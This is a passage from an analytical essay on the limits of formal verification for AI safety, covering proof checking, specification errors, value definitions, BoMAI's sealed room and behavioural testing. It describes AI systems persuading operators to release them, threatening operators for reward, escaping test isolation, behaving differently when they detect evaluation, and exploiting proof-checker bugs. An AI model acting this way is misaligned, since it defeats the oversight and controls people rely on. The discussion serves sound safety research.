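Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know that a system has the property now, no algorithm can determine whether its next version will. This doesn't follow, because in his own example the property is giving an answer to every input, and the next version of any program answers only the input 0. Every program that has the property therefore loses it, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is correct.

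A different argument does establish the conclusion for some ways of rewriting programs. Suppose a program does nothing except replace itself with another, which runs a computation and harms people if the computation halts. The first program is harmless, but its replacement is safe exactly when the computation never halts. No algorithm can correctly predict in every such case whether the replacement will be safe.

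Engineers could respond by allowing a rewrite only when a fixed checker accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the first version is safe and each accepted rewrite is too, every later version is safe. The system can still change its behaviour. For example, a lift could learn where to wait for passengers, as long as each new version keeps the doors closed while the car is moving. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting the permitted rewrites can avoid his theorem, though it also takes away some of the system's ability to improve. Löb's theorem makes the problem harder if each version must trust proofs that its successor will find later.

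He also argues that AI overseers can't solve the problem. If a second AI checks the first, people need a third to check the second, and so on. His theorem assumes that every overseer can run any program and rewrites itself in the way described above. Under those assumptions, no finite chain of overseers can provide a guarantee, because nobody has certified that the last one will keep working correctly.

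A fixed proof checker doesn't rewrite itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. People still have to trust the checker, its axioms and the hardware it runs on, but they can examine these once instead of following an endless series of changes.

Gumbau Mezquita replies that an overseer weaker than the system it checks can examine only part of that system's behaviour, and will miss violations elsewhere. This is a good objection to testing. If the overseer tests inputs 0 to 100, a system can behave well on all of them and badly on input 101. If the overseer then adds input 101, the next version can misbehave on input 102. But a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof about the lift does.

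### Complexity and proof

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because they lack a pattern that would let a program be much shorter than the list.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also an unreviewed preprint, uses this idea to argue that no verifier can approve all safe behaviour. Let x describe a situation, an AI's response and a policy. Let P(x) mean that the response complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the complexity of x. The theorem says that for any sound formal theory and all large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form

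P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the theory proved such a statement for some large n. A program could search through the theory's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then print x. This program needs to contain only the rules of the theory and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program would be much shorter than n bits, so K(x) would be less than n, which contradicts the statement.

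Hasan concludes that the theory can't certify every compliant response whose complexity exceeds some limit. But the argument shows only that the theory can't prove that x is complex. The theory may still be able to prove that x complies. For example, suppose the policy is that a car never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour, and x includes a million irregular speed readings. A program can check each reading, and a record of the checks proves that the car complied without proving how complex the readings are.

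The paper's proposed solution has the same problem. Hasan suggests attaching a separate proof to each response, much like proof-carrying code. If the theory couldn't prove that a response complied, it would contain no such proof to attach.

### Neither solvable nor sufficient

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), an unreviewed position paper with no new theorem, extends the case beyond verification. It argues that human values don't provide a single, stable target for alignment, and that even a fixed target wouldn't solve the problem.

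Part of this argument is that verification is hard. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that finite observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Other results show that even decidable verification problems, including some about neural networks, can take impractically long to solve. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people may be able to solve narrow, well-specified problems. The claim is that solving such problems won't produce a guarantee for AI in the open world, where even rare failures become a serious risk if there are enough opportunities for them.

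The final claim is that alignment wouldn't be enough, because systems that are safe individually can cause harm together. For example, two self-driving cars might each be programmed to give way to any other car. If they met at a narrow bridge, both might wait forever and block an ambulance. A proof about each car separately wouldn't rule this out. Engineers could try to prove something about the cars together, but a whole society would be far harder to model.

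This is a good reason not to treat a proof about one AI as a proof that society will be safe. The proof could still be useful, just as it is useful to prove that a car's brakes work even though working brakes don't prevent traffic jams.

### Unpredictable actions and provable limits

Yampolskiy is right that people can't predict everything a superintelligence will do, but they can still prove some things about its behavior. If it plays chess through a program that accepts only legal moves, people can prove that its next move will be legal without predicting the move or knowing how the superintelligence will choose it.

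The same goes for a gatekeeper that allows only actions people have proved harmless. These people need to understand the permitted actions, but they don't need to know which one the AI will choose or why.

Yampolskiy and his co-author also argue that a superintelligence could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it. A proof about the gatekeeper therefore has to assume that the AI can affect the world only through the gatekeeper, and that nobody removes the gatekeeper. Both assumptions may be false. For example, an AI that can send messages to its operators might persuade them to let it out.

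A limit on actions may also fail to rule out the outcome people most want to prevent. A superintelligence that makes only legal chess moves will still beat any human, so a proof that all its moves are legal would not help anyone who wanted to stop it from winning.

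## Whether the definitions capture what people care about

A proof that a cipher is secure can be correct and still fail to establish what people wanted, like the proof about legal chess moves. Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, uses examples from cryptography to work out what a proof of Friendliness could establish.

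### "Provably secure" ciphers

In 1979 Michael Rabin published a cipher with a proof that anyone who could decrypt its messages could also factor a large number, the product of two secret primes. The cipher seemed safe because nobody knows a fast way to factor such numbers. Mathematicians believe that factoring is hard but have never proved it, so Rabin's proof doesn't establish that the cipher is safe.

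Ron Rivest soon pointed out an attack that the proof didn't cover. It works if an attacker can trick the cipher's owner into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. To encrypt a number with Rabin's cipher, you square it and keep the remainder after dividing by n. Let n be 77, which is far too small for real use, and suppose the attacker doesn't know that it is 7 × 11:

1. The attacker picks 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
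2. The attacker asks the owner to decrypt 23. Four numbers have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The owner can't tell which one the attacker picked, and returns 32.
3. The attacker subtracts 10 from 32 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes.

The attacker would also have learned a prime from an answer of 45, but nothing from 10 or 67. The attack therefore works half the time, and the attacker can repeat it. Rabin's proof uses the same steps to turn any method of decrypting into a method of factoring, and an attacker can follow them by having the owner do the decrypting.

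Later attackers found other information that the definitions of security had left out. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the widely used RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Others have used the radiation a computer gives off while it runs a cipher.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new kind of digital signature with a four-page proof of its security. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the signature scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

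Muehlhauser concluded that even with a proof of Friendliness, people couldn't be certain that the specification captures everything they care about or that the proof is free of errors. He expected doubt about the specification to be worse for Friendliness than for security, because specifying Friendliness requires a lot of philosophy, which humans do badly. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people often took it to mean a complete guarantee.

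Machine checking helps much more with the second doubt. A mathematician who makes a mistake in one step in 10,000 will get a 100-step proof right 99 per cent of the time, but a 20,000-step proof only 14 per cent of the time. In a 2005 message quoted in the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that formal proofs don't become less reliable as they get longer. If the axioms are consistent and the checker works, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. Three cases from the autumn of 2026 tested the limits of this reliability.

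### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

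The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. No human could read it all. According to Mint, Alpöge acknowledged that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published the next day, expressed full confidence in the proof. Its signatories had checked four things:

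- **The statement is right.** Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
- **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
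- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The first check was quick because others had already done the work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis to Mathlib. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics gives the hypothesis in words and by Mathlib's definition, and leaves the proof blank. Neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the definition, so neither could have made the hypothesis easier to prove by changing it.

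The volunteers also had to make sure that the checkers hadn't accepted an invalid proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker written in Rust went through the whole proof in less than half an hour.

This caution was reasonable. Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people had found many that year in Lean's kernel (the small program that checks its proofs) and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had never seen one try unless asked. His own checker comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

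Understanding AI, a newsletter, wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. That is true as long as the statement and the axioms are right. Mathematicians as a whole were slower to commit. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

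### A proof that didn't match its paper

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. OpenAI said its AI had proved that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. The company published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean version that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

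Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they contain different arguments. One lemma in the paper concerns the solution N⁻¹F of an equation with a given function F. It limits the size of the solution and its first m derivatives:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

The corresponding Lean theorem has m + 5 on the right, so it requires information about five extra derivatives of F instead of four and is weaker than the lemma. Elsewhere, the paper and the code use different methods to prove different limits on the effect of pressure.

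Such mismatches are easy to produce because AI systems usually translate a proof by writing a Lean version and revising it until the checker accepts it. If the original argument is wrong, the AI has to replace it with a correct one to pass the check. Bastounis and his co-authors gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. ChatGPT corrected the factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

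OpenAI's theorem may still be true. Bastounis and his co-authors claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument, not that the argument is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The Lean version is enough for mathematicians who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but it might not be enough for a regulator. Suppose an AI company submits a report explaining why its system is safe, together with a formal proof. If the regulator reads the report and a computer checks the proof, the argument that convinced the regulator may never have been checked.

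### Faulty translations of the statement

A mistranslated statement is more dangerous than a mistranslated argument, because the checker may then verify a proof of the wrong statement. Bastounis and colleagues give an example that depends on how Lean handles undefined expressions. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 for the empty set, even though the empty set has no smallest member. A text that refers to a number that doesn't exist can therefore become Lean code about 0, and Lean will accept proofs about 0.

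The corresponding function for the largest member returns 0 if the set has no upper limit, which could be disastrous in a safety specification. Suppose a specification requires that the largest number of people an AI harms, over all the outcomes a model allows, be 0. If the model puts no limit on how many people the AI could harm, the function returns 0 and the AI satisfies the specification. A proof checker would accept a proof that the AI satisfies it, because that proof is correct.

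Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text refers to something that exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. They conclude that no AI can faithfully translate every text that makes sense and also decline to translate every text that doesn't. Like Rice's theorem, this result leaves open whether people can establish that a particular specification means what they intended.

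In practice, AI translators have made much simpler mistakes. In the spring of 2026 Meta said that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users quickly objected. Meta reported in its paper that the AI had formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy said he couldn't find any without a fatal error. Brian Nugent, who looked at a book on algebraic geometry, said that the AI had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mostly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

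These are complaints about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for language models in general. There is some evidence that models can help find mismatches. When Bastounis and his co-authors asked GPT-6 Astra about the two Navier–Stokes passages, it identified the differences in just over three minutes each time. But they had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation. It would be harder for a model to find an error that nobody suspected, especially if a similar model had made it.

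### Signal's encryption

The third case concerned software that people use. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Its researchers had used AI agents to prove that the compiled program keeps messages confidential, authenticates the people who exchange them, and limits the damage if an attacker obtains a key. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), this took four weeks, whereas teams of experts have needed years for such work.

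The news site Libnanews reported that the computer-checked proof has about 6.5 million lines and depends on about 26,000 more, which describe the security properties and how the processor works. No checker can confirm that those 26,000 lines are right, so people have to trust them, along with assumptions about the basic cryptographic components.

This is a large reduction, but the 26,000 lines required most of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". AI models helped to draft the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. The agents also flagged about 1 per cent of the code for people to recheck.

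The researchers then tested the specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. The agents proved that both faulty versions were insecure. The test is sensible because a specification that approved known bugs would be inadequate, but it can't show whether the specifications would catch a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

The proof is also limited to libsignal. As Tom's Hardware points out, someone could add code to the app that copies messages before it encrypts them, and this kind of proof probably wouldn't detect it. Users would lose their privacy even though the theorem about encryption was still true.

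Nobody has a starting point for specifying Friendliness comparable to those available for the Riemann Hypothesis and Signal. The specification for the Riemann Hypothesis was a single statement that mathematicians had agreed on in advance. Signal's specification was thousands of lines long, but the people who wrote it could draw on decades of research into what confidentiality and authentication should mean.

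### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's best-known attempt to say what a Friendly AI should do is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 essay. He starts with someone who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. She picks box A because she thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this her volition.

He then extends the idea to humanity. Roughly, an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should act where these extrapolated wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict or where the prediction is too uncertain. The aim was to avoid a fixed list of values, because an AI built by ancient Athenians to enforce their values for ever would have enforced slavery.

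This description is in English, and its terms are hard to make precise. For example, the result may depend on the order in which a person learns things. Someone who learns about farming before moral philosophy might reach different conclusions from someone who learns them in the opposite order, and both would have "known more". Stuart Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013) describes a hypothetical person who changes through a series of small moral improvements. Each version of him approves of the next, but the last holds views that the first would have found appalling. The definition has to specify whether the first version's horror counts against the result or is a mistake he would have outgrown.

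Combining people's wishes is another problem. Suppose that after all this reflection, humanity divides into three equal groups, which rank three possible futures like this:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

If two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, then whichever option the AI chooses, two thirds would prefer another. Yudkowsky answers that the AI shouldn't act where people disagree this much. But if the world is already heading for C, doing nothing favors the people who prefer C to A. Whoever writes the definition must therefore decide what counts as not acting.

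### Two attempts to write it formally

June Ku's *MetaEthical.AI* goes much further towards a formal definition. Ku wrote it as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. It assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including people's brains. The program looks for a decision procedure that matches the causal structure of a person's brain, gives a compact account of her behaviour, and makes the person out to be as rational as possible. It then works out what she would value by the standards she uses to decide what to value.

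Nobody could run this program, but an exact definition would still be progress. The definition's weak point is the step that derives a set of values from a brain. Someone who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer can't settle such questions by choosing the simplest explanation of the behaviour, because an explanation that gets someone's values completely wrong can be about as simple as the right one.

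This theorem doesn't refute Ku's definition, which also uses the brain's structure and a principle of charity that favours rational interpretations. But the principle of charity can mislead. Suppose a gambler keeps betting on red because he thinks red is "due". A program that favours rational interpretations may conclude that he simply enjoys betting on red, and an AI that acted on this conclusion would help him lose his money. The definition would need to weigh charity correctly against the other criteria, and no theorem establishes the correct weights.

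Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", tries to avoid defining human values at all. Leake developed it from 2022. In outline, it works like this:

1. A person receives a computer file containing a question, and spends a fixed period, such as a day, writing an answer in another file.
2. A mathematical formula identifies these two files by the data in them.
3. The formula then defines what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question.
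4. The person can use an answer to pass notes to another hypothetical version of herself, which gives her the equivalent of many years to think. Eventually she writes down a goal for the AI.

The AI's goal is whatever this process would produce, even though nobody carries it out. The AI would have to estimate the result, much as a mathematician can estimate a number without calculating every digit.

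The definition still has to pick out the right files in a complete description of the universe, using only mathematical terms. Leake wrote about this difficulty and the related one of defining what it means to replace one file with another while everything else stays the same. Suppose someone has copied the question to a second computer, where an attacker is writing his own answer. If the formula picks out that computer, the attacker decides the AI's goal. Even if the formula picks out the right computer, the person might make a mistake during her hypothetical years of thought, or change in ways that nobody would endorse.

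### Definitions of harm

Harm might be easier to define than everything good. An action is usually said to harm you if it leaves you worse off than you would have been without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses causal models to make this definition precise. In one of its examples, half of the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are equal, but the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it.

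However, the comparison gives the wrong answer in other cases. Suppose an AI switches off a patient's ventilator, and a second AI would have done so a minute later if the first had not. The patient is hardly worse off than if the first AI had done nothing, so by this definition the first AI did her almost no harm. The second AI did nothing, so both could meet a specification that forbids serious harm even though the patient died.

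Under the definition, an act can also count as harmful when it harms no one. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, but Batman doesn't seem to have harmed him.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a different definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They ask whether an action actually caused the outcome, using a theory of causation designed for cases like the two AIs, and compare the outcome with a default level of well-being. This handles the ventilator case, because the first AI caused the death even though the second was ready to cause it. It also handles the golf clubs case if Robin's default is to have none.

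But someone has to choose the default. Suppose a medical AI withholds a cheap antidote from a patient who has swallowed poison. The AI has harmed her if the default is the care that hospitals normally provide, but not if the default is what would happen without any hospital. A judge can decide this case by case, but a formal specification needs a rule that sets the default in every situation, including those that arise only because a superintelligence exists.

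### What happens to values the objective leaves out

An imperfect definition might still be good enough if small omissions had small effects. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examine this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the world has several attributes, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so once the AI has used them fully, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes.

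"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the AI keeps improving the world according to its objective until the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

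Suppose a village has 100 units of water a day to divide between crops and drinking. If c units go to crops and d to drinking, the value to the villagers is log₁₀(c × d). They need both, and each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. An AI allocates the water, but its objective includes only crops.

| Water for crops (the AI's score) | Water for drinking | Value to the villagers |
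|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
| 80 | 20 | 3.20 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −2.00 |

At first the AI makes the villagers better off, so its objective would look good in early tests. The value then falls without limit as the AI's score approaches 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which this happens for any incomplete objective.

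Leaving a value out is much worse here than giving it the wrong weight. Suppose the objective gives drinking water only a tenth of its proper weight, so the AI maximises log₁₀ c + 0.1 × log₁₀ d. It then allocates about 91 units to crops and 9 to drinking, which is worth 2.92 to the villagers. They lose something, but they survive. People who write a specification might therefore do better to look for missing values than to perfect the weights of those they have. This depends on the objective giving each extra unit of water for a given use less value than the last. If each extra unit counted the same, the AI would give all the water to crops even if the weights were almost correct.

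The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute always competes for resources with the ones in the objective, which isn't always true. If the AI needs villagers to harvest the crops, it has a reason to give them water. An AI that could build harvesting robots might lose that reason.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they update the objective as the AI works. In the example, people could stop the AI when the split reached 50–50. But they would need to notice the problem in time, and the AI would have to accept the change. Corrigibility would help with getting the AI to accept it, but Nayebi proved that corrigibility doesn't guarantee that people benefit.

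### Specifying narrow properties

Supporters of formal verification can reply that nobody needs to define Friendliness, because engineers can specify and prove narrow properties, such as keeping a message secret. Signal is good evidence for this. Tom's Hardware reports that earlier proofs took twenty years' work for the seL4 microkernel and six for the CompCert verified compiler, so proofs of narrow properties now take far less work.

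Experts largely agree on what these properties mean, which isn't true of Friendliness. Known bugs also provide test cases for the specification, whereas there is no record of past failures by superintelligences. Even so, Cade Metz of *The New York Times* notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use a program. Properties of physical systems also depend on a correct world model.

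It is harder to know how much a collection of narrow properties would achieve. Suppose the villagers can't specify everything they value, but can prove that the AI will always leave at least 10 units of water for drinking. The AI will then give 90 units to crops and 10 to drinking, for a value of 2.95. That is not far below the best possible 3.40, and much better than the result with no constraint.

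But if the villagers also need water for washing and the constraint doesn't mention it, the AI will allocate none, and proving more theorems about drinking water wouldn't change that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argue that a powerful AI pursuing a task within a set of constraints will take resources from anything that neither the task nor the constraints mention.

How serious an omission from the specification is depends on what the system can affect. The designers of a firewall have a reasonable chance of listing the ways it could do harm. An AI that ran a company could affect its employees' health, its customers' privacy, the local river and the next election. Its designers would have to mention all of these in the specification, or rely on people to notice what was missing in time to correct it.

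## Whether theorems about ideal agents hold for trained neural networks

A specification is useful only if some system meets it, and most theorems about Friendly AI concern systems nobody has built. Theorists define an agent by an equation, for example as whatever maximises a certain sum, and prove what follows from it.

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs using huge collections of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and repeatedly adjust them to improve the network's score on training tasks. They choose how to score the network, but nobody writes down the goal it ends up with. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a town where every customer has a green door. The robot might learn to deliver to customers or to green doors, and its training score would be the same either way. A theorem about agents that deliver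 to customers would apply only in the first case.

### The unambitious agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a certain very intelligent agent would probably, in the end, have no reason to seek power over the outside world. It learns by reinforcement, which means that it chooses actions to earn a numerical reward. A capable agent of this kind would normally have a reason to seek power, because it could then give itself the maximum reward and stop anyone from interfering. Their agent, BoMAI (short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), lacks this reason because of how people would house and reward it:

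1. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads BoMAI's messages, types replies and gives it rewards.
2. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and any rewards still to come are 0.
4. Whatever BoMAI causes outside the room therefore happens too late to affect the reward it is trying to maximise.

For example, BoMAI might be able to persuade the operator to go out and bribe a politician. But the episode's rewards would be fixed before the operator left, so BoMAI would gain nothing.

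BoMAI starts with a list of possible world models and a probability for each, and it revises the probabilities as it learns. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, which is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's help becomes increasingly rare, because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. They also prove that BoMAI's expected reward per episode is, in the long run, at least as high as the mentor's.

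Even an accurate world model might be dangerous. BoMAI could model its reward as the number the operator types or as the number stored in a particular memory cell. The two models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting a process that would later alter the cell, so it would have a reason to influence the outside world after all.

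Cohen and his co-authors deal with this by penalising models that need a lot of memory to simulate an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells has an initial probability proportional to βˡ, where β is between 0 and 1. Suppose β is 1/10 and the dangerous model needs three more cells to track events outside the room. If the two models are otherwise equally probable, the dangerous one starts out 1,000 times less probable. BoMAI's observations don't change this ratio, because both models predict them equally well.

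They call a world model "benign" if the rewards in it don't depend on anything outside the room that BoMAI influences during the same episode. Their safety theorem is:

As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The proof relies on three claims. First, with enough experience, BoMAI's chosen model becomes arbitrarily accurate. Second, if β is small enough, this model probably ends up using no more memory than the true model. Third, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. The third claim is an assumption. Cohen and his co-authors support it with their finding that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this is only loosely related to what the proof needs.

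The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and until then BoMAI may plan with a dangerous model. It would also be hard to tell when the danger had passed, because BoMAI's model need not contain anything people would recognise as a description of the world (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*).

Nobody can run BoMAI. The theorems require the true world model to be among the models it considers, so it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and his co-authors call BoMAI "not remotely tractable" and hope people can use the same safety features in practical systems.

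### The sealed room

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. The 2019 paper includes a design for a room that blocks every known way for information to get out. If the design missed one, and BoMAI could use its circuits to send radio signals, it could hire someone to threaten the operator into giving it the maximum reward before the episode ended. The true world model would then no longer be benign, so learning more about the world would make BoMAI more dangerous. Assumptions like this failed in 2026, when some test environments turned out not to be isolated as their developers had believed. Großmann cites an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

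Even a perfectly sealed room might not make a trained network safe. BoMAI by definition ignores everything after the current episode, but a network trained in the same room with the same rewards might still learn to care about what happens after the episode ends. Training wouldn't necessarily correct this, because pursuing a later goal need not reduce the network's reward during the episode. The theorem wouldn't apply to such a network, which could persuade the operator to do something harmful outside the room.

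### What tests can't distinguish

Developers could test whether a network behaves like the ideal agent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what they could learn this way, under three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite number of interactions.
- An AI can respond to cues that suggest it is being tested.
- Two possible AIs behave identically in all the tests but differently elsewhere.

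The developers then can't tell from any test of behaviour which of the two AIs they have. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't present it as a universal impossibility result. It matters in practice only if such pairs of AIs are likely.

In one example, agents must cross a grid containing lava. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Both behave safely in all 1,000 test layouts because every one has guardrails beside the bridge, but only half of the real layouts do. Santos-Grueiro also used ordinary training methods to make a small language model follow the rules when its instructions clearly signalled an evaluation and behave differently otherwise. This experiment shows that such models can exist, but not that developers are likely to produce one by accident.

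Making tests more realistic helps. Let I be the amount of information that an AI's input gives it about whether it is in a test or in real use, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between the two by at most

√(2I).

If I is 0.02, the limit is 0.2, so an action that occurs in 1 per cent of tests could occur in up to 21 per cent of real cases. To lower the limit to one in a million, developers would have to reduce I to 5 × 10⁻¹³. Some cues, such as control of a real power grid, are also very hard to fake, and an AI could behave well until it had that control.

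### The cost of checking every input

A proof about the network itself could cover inputs that nobody has tested. If the network performs a fixed number of calculations, Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that always determines whether it has a given property, but the algorithm may take far too long.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Once you know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but Großmann cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. An input that violates the property is easy to confirm once found, but computer scientists generally believe that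 no algorithm can quickly determine, for every network, whether such an input exists.

Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, can be even harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each position in a text looks up information from only one other position. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the time this takes in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. If "accepting" an input means responding to it with a forbidden action, this is the basic safety question of whether any input can trigger that action. It is equally hard to decide whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs, which developers might want to know after an update.

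The difficulty arises because a small transformer can recognise a very long calculation. For example, it can check whether a text counts in binary from 0000 to 1111 by comparing each number with the one before. In a more elaborate construction, the shortest text the transformer accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, although the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. When n is 10, the text has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols.

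Real language models limit the length of their input, so nobody could give them a text that long. But there are still far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Bergsträßer and colleagues report substantial progress in verifying simpler feed-forward networks, where there is an annual competition for verification software. But they say that transformers "remain largely out of reach".

### Networks trained to be verifiable

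These results concern the networks of each kind that are hardest to verify, but developers can choose which networks to build. They could train networks to have a structure that suits the verifier, and use only those it can verify. Suppose that 290 of the 300 ReLU units each stay on or stay off for all permitted inputs. The verifier then need only consider the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of the other ten. Similarly, Bergsträßer and his co-authors suggest looking for types of transformer that can't encode large counters, because these may be easier to verify.

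A network that is easy to verify might not be capable enough to be useful. In *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint whose proofs had not been fully checked by computer, Yao (2025) argues that greater capability makes safety harder to verify. Yao claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which in practice is about as discouraging as the result for ReLU networks. But Yao assumes that a network can implement any rule on a large set of inputs, and that more capable networks can do this for larger sets. Developers who wanted a verifiable network would deliberately avoid this much flexibility, because they would only need the network to do the tasks people want. Whether such a network could handle a task as broad as running a company is still an open question.

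### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the network

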